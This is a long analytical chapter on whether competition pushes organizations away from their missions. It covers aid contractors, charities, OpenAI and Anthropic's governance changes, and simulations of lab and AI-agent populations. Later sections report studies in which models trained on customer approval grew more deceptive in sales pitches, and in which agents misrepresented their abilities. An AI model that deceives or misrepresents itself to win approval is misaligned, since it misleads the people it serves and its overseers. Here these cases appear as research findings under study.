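Commercial contractors advising Kyrgyzstan's government on economic reform behaved in much the same way. They worked under one-year contracts, and donors often asked Kyrgyz officials whether to renew them. The contractors tolerated officials who blocked reforms. They also paid for trips abroad that one contractor admitted were in effect bribes. Among dozens of projects up to 1999, Cooley and Ron found only one that a contractor ended because officials would not cooperate.

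The case of wartime Bosnia is closer to a before-and-after comparison. At first the International Committee of the Red Cross was the only organization inspecting prisoner-of-war camps. It insisted on private interviews and registered each prisoner so that it could find out if anyone disappeared after talking. UN troops and European monitors then began their own inspections, partly to show donors that they were useful. They had little training and demanded less than the Red Cross did. Prison commanders could now choose the less demanding inspectors, or turn the Red Cross away by saying that someone had already inspected the camp. The less demanding inspectors gained access and the Red Cross lost some, even though no one was bidding for inspection contracts, so short contracts cannot explain this case.

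Bosnia is also a clear case of adaptation. After the war, many local groups that had worked on psychological trauma moved into reconstruction when donors' priorities changed, although they had no particular expertise in it. Cooley and Ron's three cases show that a well-informed, professional funder can have low targeting accuracy if its contracts penalize organizations for reporting bad news. The cases cannot show how common any of this is, because Cooley and Ron selected them.

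### What predicted growth in Minneapolis–St. Paul

To find out which charities grow, researchers have to follow a group of them over time. In *Networks and Organizational Growth*, Galaskiewicz, Bielefeld and Dowell (2006) followed the panel of Minneapolis–St. Paul charities whose mission statements Koch and colleagues later studied. They measured growth by inflation-adjusted spending from 1980 to 1994 and related it to each charity's reputation, links with other nonprofits, and ties to the local elite.

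The study measured reputation by asking prominent residents which charities had outstanding achievements or provided essential services. It also asked nonprofit managers which charities had coped well with hard times or were well thought of by corporations and foundations. A charity had elite ties if prominent residents supported it or used its services.

The table converts their estimates into yearly growth for 1988–94. For each trait, it compares charities one standard deviation above the average with charities one standard deviation below it. Most charities fall between these two levels.

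| Trait | Reliant on donations and volunteers: high vs. low | Reliant on fees and paid staff: high vs. low |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 15% vs. −1% | 9% vs. 19% |
| Links to well-connected nonprofits | 10% vs. 4% | 8% vs. 22% |
| Ties to the local elite | 9% vs. 4% | 5% vs. 25% |

Donors and volunteers evidently favored charities that were well known and well connected. Among charities that relied on fees, the obscure ones grew faster. Galaskiewicz and colleagues suggest that contacts take time and money to maintain and matter little to paying customers.

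Self-promotion also predicted growth for part of the period. The researchers counted how many kinds of audience each charity had targeted with a public relations campaign, such as the general public, politicians or private funders. From 1988 to 1994, each additional audience was associated with about two percentage points more growth a year. From 1980 to 1988 it made no difference. A charity that was already growing might also have had more money for publicity, so this is only modest evidence that promotion increases growth.

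The best model explained only 7% of the variation in growth rates in the first period and 20% in the second. As in Koch and colleagues' study, the results cover only the charities that stayed in the panel to the end. Galaskiewicz and colleagues adjusted for this using each charity's age, but that can't correct for the possibility that the charities most devoted to their missions were more likely to fail.

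The fee-funded charities that grew fast had not necessarily abandoned their missions. One of them, a suburban detoxification center, increased its spending from about $200,000 in 1980 to $2.7 million in 1994. It had almost no donations, few contacts and little reputation. It grew by adding services and treating people from neighboring counties, while keeping the same director and address. By 1993, fees and insurance payments supplied 78% of its revenue. Its mission stayed the same, though a researcher who knew only its growth and funding might have guessed that it had drifted.

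The result for donations is harder to interpret because reputation is not the same as effectiveness. Charities with more elite ties at the start of the 1980s had better reputations in 1988, as did those with better-connected partners in 1984, even after adjusting for earlier reputations. Some of that reputation may therefore have come from their connections. The elite's opinions and the managers' opinions were also correlated at above 0.88, although the questions were quite different. Both groups may have recognized good work, as may funders, in which case donors who reward reputation have high targeting accuracy. But if the same famous names came to everyone's mind, those donors have low accuracy.

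None of these studies compares a charity's later growth with what it achieved for the people it serves. The covariance between the two is the most direct measure of whether funders reward progress on the mission, and calculating it requires a record of results that doesn't depend on the charity's accounts or fame. For hospitals and schools, researchers can often use patients' survival or pupils' test scores. But patients and parents have some experience of the service they choose, so even if the best hospitals and schools grow fastest, donors who pay to tutor children they never meet may still reward something else.

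## A worked case: AI developers with the same stated mission

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same investors, researchers and computing power, and both say they exist to make advanced AI good for humanity. Each has changed its structure or its safety commitments while growing very large, and has publicly explained most of these changes. They are a useful case for trying out the steps so far, although two companies and a few smaller related ones are a very small population.

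### OpenAI: from donations to ordinary shares

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its backers committed $1 billion, and the organization expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI restated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy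 alone would not be enough.

Staying there cost far more than donors gave. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) announced a cap of 100 times their investment for the first investors, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. The company would focus on new technology, "not commercial products," and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

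That plan lasted about a year. By 2020, according to OpenAI's history, the organization had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product.

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

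A year later OpenAI wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It proposed that the company run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the final plan of October 2025 left the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

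The profit caps disappeared. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old rules, it would have received every dollar above the caps. Now it gains roughly a quarter of each additional dollar of value, or more if it receives the extra shares.

OpenAI also cut its mission statement from several sentences to one that does not mention safety. Willison (2026) found the change in the 2024 tax filing when he compared versions for *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation can veto decisions on safety grounds. The loss of the promise to stop and assist a rival may matter more. In *Our principles*,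 Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat that promise.

### Anthropic: commercial from the start

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to convert from a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which is almost the wording the company used in 2023.

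To protect this purpose, Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. It now has that majority. But according to Gioino, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. For its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic also gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

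Anthropic's main safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle (quoted in PC Gamer). Firstpost reported that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside reviewers and recommendations for the whole industry. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

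Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In the same month, OpenAI raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

### Adaptation, selection or entry?

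| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit (2015), capped-profit company (2019), public benefit corporation (2025) | Public benefit corporation from the start, listed in 2026 | Adaptation at OpenAI, entry at Anthropic |
| Wording of the mission | Lost its references to financial return and to safety | Almost unchanged since 2023 | Adaptation at OpenAI |
| Promise to hold back | Stop and assist a careful rival (2018), missing from the 2026 principles | Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023), withdrawn in 2026 | Adaptation at both |
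| Money | $137 million in cash as a nonprofit, $15 billion in one round in 2026 | $81.3 billion from its listing alone | Selection, if developers that kept stricter terms grew more slowly |

Most of the documented changes are adaptation, because organizations rewrote their own rules, but the threat of selection seems to have caused some of them. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but the staff could leave for a competitor within days. The aid group in Goma that could not risk protesting was in a similar position. The selection term in the Price equation would be zero in both cases, because the resources never moved.

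The departures also changed OpenAI itself, because safety-minded directors and researchers left while Altman stayed. This change was partly selection among the company's people, but an outsider who treats the company as one unit would count it all as adaptation.

There is little direct evidence of selection between developers. OpenAI raised more than $1.1 billion soon after it began to offer investors a return, many times its cash donations as a nonprofit, but this compares OpenAI only with its earlier self. Testing for selection would also require knowing how developers that refused such terms fared. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is one candidate because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its record could show whether a developer can stay competitive without products, although its founder's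 reputation could also explain its success or failure.

The entry of new developers has had mixed effects. Anthropic has a strong stated concern for safety, but it accepted investors from the beginning. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another OpenAI leader who founded her own company, set up a body like the Trust to guard the mission. In 2024 OpenAI listed "vibrant competition" among the results of its progress and suggested that its leadership could inspire others to advance the mission. Earlier, in its Charter, it had worried that competition would leave too little time for safety precautions.

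### The case for staying at the frontier

The developers' argument starts from the claim in OpenAI's Charter that only an organization building the most advanced systems can do much to influence how they affect the world. Building them takes more computing power than donors will pay for, so the developer needs investors, who need a prospect of profit. A developer that refuses their money on principle loses its influence to others who care less about safety.

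OpenAI adds that products serve the mission directly. It says it learned from its first product how much safety in real use differs from what it had expected in the laboratory, and that ChatGPT brought the benefits of AI to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom paid nothing. The company's growth also makes the Foundation richer. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI.

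Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause is a version of the same argument. If one developer stops, the others will still build the dangerous systems, and the one that stopped will have less say over them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

This reasoning is sound in principle, as it was for the tutoring charity that raised new money. Suppose one developer spends 20% of $1 billion a year on safety research and another spends 2% of $50 billion. The second spends five times as much on safety, $1 billion against $200 million. But unlike a charity's extra fundraising dinners, which are at worst a waste, the second developer's other $49 billion may fund more dangerous systems and push its rivals to hurry. Whether growth serves the mission depends on how much of that would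 have happened without it, which nobody knows.

### The case that capital now sets the goal

Critics reply that the mission has become a justification for whatever the next round of funding requires. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never really chose its present structure; having started as a nonprofit, it was "constrained in how it could evolve in response to the need for funds." He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors can remove the Trust, which should keep the trustees from going too far. But that power is a weakness for the mission, because trustees who must avoid upsetting investors can protect safety only while it remains affordable.

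Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments and now expect its safety work not to interfere much with its business plans. He also reads the company's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence of drift, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors, and a company wholly devoted to safety would have to write a similar one.

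Anthropic's spending commitments are stronger evidence. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion for computing power, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the rate of $16.8 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so the commitments may be much easier to meet than that comparison suggests, but Anthropic needs to keep growing unless it can cancel or resell much of what it has ordered. A pause that would have been affordable in 2023 could now threaten the company, even if its leaders care about safety as much as before. Aid groups that had to recover their set-up costs faced the same problem on a far smaller scale.

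### Evidence that could separate the two

Only cases where growth conflicts with the mission can distinguish the two explanations, because otherwise both predict the same behavior. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company would license some technology to fund its work, but never when doing so was contrary to the mission. A record of large contracts that OpenAI turned down for this reason would support the developers' account, especially if the refusals brought no good publicity. A costly delay to a model that competitors were about to match would also support it.

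OpenAI says it built its first product because it needed to raise capital. The lessons about safety and the benefits to users may be real, but OpenAI describes the lessons as something it learned while building the product. The change therefore fails the test of whether an organization would have done the same without the money. This shows that capital determined the means, at least in 2020, but not that OpenAI stopped wanting the original end, since a developer sincerely convinced that it needed $10 billion would have made the same choice.

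Anthropic's position allows a cleaner test because it depends on a condition that could change. If competition is the reason it won't pause alone, it should support a binding rule that slows every developer, and comply even when the rule costs it revenue. If it raised new objections once its rivals had agreed to such a rule, the critics' explanation would be much more plausible.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving is also relevant evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The Foundation had received its shares only two months earlier, so that ratio is weak evidence of its intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026. If grants keep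 rising with the value of the shares, the company's growth is at least paying for charity. But funding medical research is different from making AGI safe, and even generous grants would not settle whether the company itself had drifted.

Researchers could also compare both companies with AI developers of similar size that never adopted such a mission. They could record what fraction of its computing power each company gives to safety research, how long it tests a model before release, and what it does when a test goes badly. If OpenAI and Anthropic looked no different from the rest, their missions would probably have little effect on their behavior.

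### Why the Price equation cannot settle it

The equation requires a mission share for each developer, and the two sides disagree about what to count. Under OpenAI's Charter, building safe AGI is one way to fulfill the mission. A developer that spends 10% of its budget on safety research and 90% on building and running more capable models could therefore report a mission share of almost 100%, while a critic could put it at 10%. If a developer counts growth as part of the mission, its growth can never appear as drift.

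Even with an agreed measure, there would be too few organizations to compare. With two developers, the selection term shows only whether the one with the higher mission share grew faster, and the shuffling test cannot give a probability below one half. Adding Safe Superintelligence and Murati's company would lower that minimum to 1 in 24, as with the four invented charities, but only if all four developers published comparable figures.

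OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent cases either. They share a history, hire from the same pool of researchers and watch each other closely. Both moved away from promises to hold back, which is consistent with a shared competitive pressure, but Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause if OpenAI and others had made one too.

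## Simulating a population of competing agents

OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample for a statistical test, and nobody can rerun the past ten years with more patient investors. In a simulation, a researcher can create a hundred organizations, run their history fifty times, and then run it again without competition. But because the researcher chooses the rules, a simulation can show what a certain kind of competition would do but can't show whether real donors or investors behave that way.

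### What goes into a simulation

To simulate the tutoring charities, the researcher first chooses a trait that varies among them, such as the fraction of its budget that each charity spends on tutoring. Each charity keeps its fraction from year to year, and a new charity copies the fraction of an existing one with a small random change. The researcher also sets rules for how a charity's spending affects its donations, which charities close, and which ones new charities copy.

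The researcher also needs a control run without selection, in which charities close at random and newcomers copy a random survivor, because copying itself may be biased. If each new charity copied an existing budget but added a little fundraising, the average mission share would fall even if donors ignored how charities spent their money. In the averages, this would look just like selection, as forgetting did among Nettle's singers. A researcher who records every copy can also use the Price equation to separate copying bias from selection.

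### Laboratories that publish more

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 research laboratories that live by publishing. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, from 1 to 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives (results that support a wrong hypothesis). Care takes time, so the probability that a lab starts a study in a given step is

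$$h = 1-0.2\log_{10} e$$

The probability that a study supports a wrong hypothesis is

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

where *W* is the probability that a study supports a true one. In the basic version *W* is 0.8, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. The table works out what these assumptions imply for three labs.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Papers that are wrong |
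|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes, and a new lab copies the most successful of another ten. The new lab's effort occasionally differs slightly from the original's, and is equally likely to be higher or lower. No lab changes its methods during its lifetime, and none cheats. All labs began with an effort of 75. Over a million steps, effort fell and false discoveries rose, because careless labs published more and were therefore copied more often. No director ever lowered her standards, just as Alchian's businessmen never adjusted their workforce.

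Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies. Whenever another lab failed to confirm a result, the original lab lost 100 times the value of a paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. The penalty could make careless labs worse off on average, but some always escaped it. Those labs became the most successful, and newcomers copied them.

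There is less evidence that this happens in real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time despite repeated calls for larger samples. The lack of improvement is consistent with a profession that doesn't reward better methods, but the model predicts a decline.

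A later check of the model shows why control runs matter. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer who had not seen the original code rebuilt the model from its written description. In the original, a coding error meant that the trait for how much of their research labs devoted to checking others' work had no effect on what the labs did, so selection could not act on it. The trait still rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, because it started close to zero and could not go below it, which left more room for random increases than for decreases. Smaldino and McElreath took this rise for weak selection, but a control run without selection would have shown much the same rise.

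In the corrected version, checking rose to nearly 100% of studies before it fell again. Effort still ended low, so the main conclusion survived.

### Twenty agents doing arithmetic

In a simulation built from formulas, a trait can affect only what the programmer wrote down, but the traits of AI agents may have effects that nobody planned. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each round, every agent had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The model's separate reasoning mode was off, so any working had to appear in the text it wrote.

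Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word).

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation." The request did not mention the market. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could plan or adapt.

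In the control, no agent paid or charged anything. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and altered copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
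| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The first agents did not last because of the payment rules. When errors are fined, an agent that is right with probability *p* gains an average of 100 − 500(1 − *p*) per round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the token market, the average first agent lost 209 a round. Even in the last round, the average answer in that market cost 160 and earned 100, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

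The surviving instructions are easy to interpret. Agents ended up with lines such as "Double-check your calculations" when errors were heavily penalized, and "Silence is mandatory" when token use was.

Selection was also much harsher in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the control runs. In the runs with a fine for errors, an average of about five of the 20 founding lines survived, compared with nearly seven in the control.

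Ten runs are too few to tell whether the control's rise from 38% to 67% was chance. Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that Claude tends to make instructions more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which would raise both accuracy and length. If so, some of the improvement in the market that fined errors would have happened without the fines. Accuracy in that market rose by 57 percentage points but ended only 27 points above the control.

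That 27-point gap may understate the effect of selection. The control replaced two agents per round, while the market that fined errors replaced an average of only 0.74, so any bias in the rewriting had more opportunities to build up in the control. In the token market, such a bias would have worked against selection, because accuracy there fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control. These accuracy gaps are all statistically significant. Answers were also longer in the market that fined errors, but that difference is not significant, so selection may not have caused it.

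Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as showing that these conditions are sufficient for selection, and don't estimate how common such selection is. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. The two markets differ in two ways at once, and no market charged for both errors and tokens. The agents never traded or communicated. The researchers supplied the copying rule, so the results don't measure how often real businesses copy the instructions of profitable agents.

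The token market is unrealistic because its customers keep paying for answers that are 90% wrong. Most real customers would notice the errors, but a donor who pays for another family's tutoring might not.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with length, although nobody rewarded wrong answers. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the control, so it came from the model and not from either market.

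The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's growth factor is *w* = *a* − *bx*, where *x* is the number of tokens it uses and *b* is the effect of each token on growth. If *z* is its accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=-b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$$

The formula for growth does not include accuracy, but accurate agents use more tokens, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection reduces accuracy. A similar effect occurred among the charities, where good tutors came with high overheads. Donors rewarded quality, so the mission share fell. If they had rewarded low overheads instead, the average quality of tutoring would have fallen, and only a measure of what children learn would have revealed it.

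### Cooperation across generations

Charities with the same mission could all do better by agreeing to limit fundraising that only takes money from each other, but each has a reason to break the agreement. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a similar conflict among AI agents in an early paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They had 12 agents play a game in random pairs. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. The giver could see how generous its partner had recently been to someone else.

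After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving increased in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, average resources declined slightly in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

The successful Claude runs began with average gifts of 50–54% of an agent's resources, and the two that failed began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses when initial gifts fall below some threshold, but five runs are weak evidence for this. The models are two years old, so the results are a poor guide to how current models behave.

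It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. The agents knew that the best half would survive, and the new ones tried to improve on what they read. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so giving could have risen through rewriting alone. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out, and they had no control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used.

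A newer study suggests that the number of competitors matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that was built on one of three models and told to be either collective or selfish. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. In one of the three games, contributions doubled in value and the whole group shared the result equally.

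After 2,000 generations, 40% of users who played this game in groups of four still had collective assistants, but only 11% of those in groups of 64 did. Average earnings were 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best in the small groups, and 4% in the large ones. Random changes of attitude went in both directions equally often, so without selection about half the users would have had collective assistants.

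A contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar in a group of four but only 3 cents in a group of 64, so cooperating costs more in the larger group. Willis and colleagues also point to competition between groups, since a small group may by chance consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than members of other groups and attract imitators. In the two-level Price equation, this is selection between groups working against selection within them. If charities behave in the same way, 64 of them will find it harder to limit their fundraising than four would. But real charities can talk to each other and make agreements, which these assistants could not.

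### Training on an audience's approval

Competition can also change an AI model without anyone copying or replacing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same product and asked 20 simulated customers which they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning pitches. They repeated this with election statements, judged by simulated voters, and with social media posts.

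El and Zou's abstract, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, but they come from different training methods. When the model was trained only on winning pitches, customers chose it over the untrained version 56.3% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When it was also trained to predict customers' comments, customers chose it 55.9% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand.

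The other model, Qwen3-8B, gained less than one percentage point in sales, but the share of its pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first method and 1.27% with the second. This weakens the claim that more deception is a trade-off for competitive success, because here deception increased with almost no gain in sales.

El and Zou found more harmful content in nine of ten comparisons across the three settings, so training on approval probably carries a risk. But they compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A control model trained on randomly picked pitches would show how much of the increase came from the customers' preferences.

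Customers in this experiment choose between two pitches, but the same model writes both, and its behavior then changes. The model adapts, much as a fundraising director does by reusing whichever letter raised the most money. Pilgrim and colleagues describe another example of adaptation, from work by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities.

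| Study | How behavior changes | Selection or training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaldino and McElreath | New labs copy productive ones | Selection |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Altered copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones | Selection |
| Vallinder and Hughes | New agents revise the survivors' strategies | Selection mixed with deliberate revision |
| Willis and colleagues | Users copy better-paid users | Selection through imitation |
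| El and Zou | A model trains on the messages that won | Training |

### A version for charities

None of these studies has agents that choose between serving a mission and raising money for it. A simple model of that choice needs no computer. Suppose donors give the same total every year, and charities spend it all on either service or fundraising. A fraction *t* of the donors' money follows service, so each charity's part of it is proportional to what the charity spent on service. The rest of the money follows fundraising in the same way. Here *t* is the donors' targeting accuracy. A charity with a mission share of *z* then has the growth factor

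$$w=t\,\frac{z}{\bar z}+(1-t)\,\frac{1-z}{1-\bar z}$$

where *z* with a bar is the average mission share of all the money. The average growth factor is 1, so the selection term of the Price equation is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\frac{t-\bar z}{\bar z\,(1-\bar z)}$$

This is negative when the average mission share is above *t* and positive when it is below, so the average moves toward the donors' targeting accuracy as long as charities still differ.

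Suppose the average mission share is 85% and *t* is 60%. Service makes up 85% of spending but attracts only 60% of the money, or 71 cents for each dollar spent. Fundraising makes up the other 15% of spending and attracts 40% of the money, or $2.67 for each dollar spent. Charities that do more fundraising will therefore grow, even though service attracts most of the money. As fundraising becomes more common, it brings in less per dollar, and once the average mission share falls to 60%, both kinds of spending bring in exactly a dollar for each dollar spent.

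This result depends on the rule for dividing donations and on the fixed total. If fundraising also brings in new money, the simulation needs to record how much. *Competition with a Common Purpose* (Jaag, 2026) separates these effects for two charities. *Lift* is half the change in their combined donations, and *shift* is half the change in the difference between them. If a campaign brings one charity $10 and costs the other $6, its lift is $2 and its shift is $8.

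In Jaag's model, charities that value each other's work more choose campaigns with more lift and less shift. The model covers a single moment, so no charity grows or closes, but over time selection could undo that choice. If the two charities start out equal and equally effective, lift helps the mission but doesn't change their relative size. A charity that campaigned for the whole cause would therefore lose ground to a rival that advertised only itself, even though the resulting shift wouldn't help the mission.

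An experiment with AI agents could test whether these predictions hold when agents find their own ways to raise money. It could combine the following parts:

- Each agent receives the same mission, which is to answer arithmetic questions from pupils who cannot pay. The rest of its instructions vary.
- Agents buy tokens with donations and use them either to answer questions or to write appeals. A program checks every answer, so the researcher always knows how much service each agent provides.
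- Some simulated donors see the number of correct answers, while the others see only the appeals. The researcher varies the first group's part of the money from none to all of it.
- The researcher also varies how much of the money raised by appeals is new and how much comes from other agents.
- Bankrupt agents leave, and altered copies of agents that have grown replace them. The mission statement stays the same in every copy.
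- In the control, agents leave at random, at the same rate as in the run it is compared with.

In the first set of runs, the agents should receive no feedback, as in the arithmetic markets, so that they cannot adapt. A second set could show them their donations and let them revise their instructions. Any additional drift in those runs would come from adaptation, either alone or combined with selection. A third set could test the effect of new organizations entering by replacing some of the copies with agents that write their own instructions from scratch.

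### What each result would mean

The main comparison is between the runs with competition and their controls.

| Result compared with the control | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lower mission share, fewer correct answers in total | Competition favors growth at the mission's expense |
| Lower mission share, more correct answers in total | The population drifts, but growth pays for more service than the drift costs |
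| Equal or higher mission share, at least as many correct answers | Selection does not favor growth over the mission at that level of targeting accuracy |
| Similar change in both | The change comes from how the AI model rewrites instructions |

A high mission share with fewer correct answers would suggest a problem with correlated traits. The agents might be spending most of their tokens on pupils but teaching them badly, perhaps because donors count answers without checking them.

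The most useful result would be the targeting accuracy at which the selection term changes sign. In the simple model, this threshold equals the current average mission share. If AI agents drifted even when donors were more accurate than that, the researcher could read the agents' appeals to find out why. The agents might, for example, have begun to exaggerate their results, as the trained models did in some sales pitches. A funder could compare the threshold with existing estimates of real donors' accuracy, though these are rough.

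Competition need not harm useful work. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a population of AI agents in which those that contribute to later success build up wealth, survive longer and are more likely to seed new agents. In one run, agents that carried out tasks left many descendants, while planning agents left few. Agents in this system are paid for useful results, which corresponds to donors with high targeting accuracy.

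Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. Witesman and Heiss (2016) simulated nonprofits, but they were testing whether sharing resources favors some social goals over others.

The closest existing study, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), is a later version of the laboratory model in which labs pay for their studies with grants. In each step, ten labs apply and one receives a grant. The funder chooses the most rigorous applicant some fraction of the time and otherwise picks at random, so this fraction measures how accurately the funder targets rigor. New labs still copy those that publish most.

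When grants were small, a funder could substantially reduce false discoveries if it chose applicants by rigor about 20% of the time. With very large grants, methods could deteriorate even if the funder always chose the most rigorous applicant. Labs that happened to win money early could publish many papers before they needed more funding, and newcomers copied them.

The 20% figure probably doesn't carry over to charities. The model awards the rest of its grants at random, whereas donors who respond to appeals reward fundraising. Rigor also takes a lab no extra time in this version, and labs spend nothing on their applications, but a charity that moves money from fundraising to service gives up some of its income.

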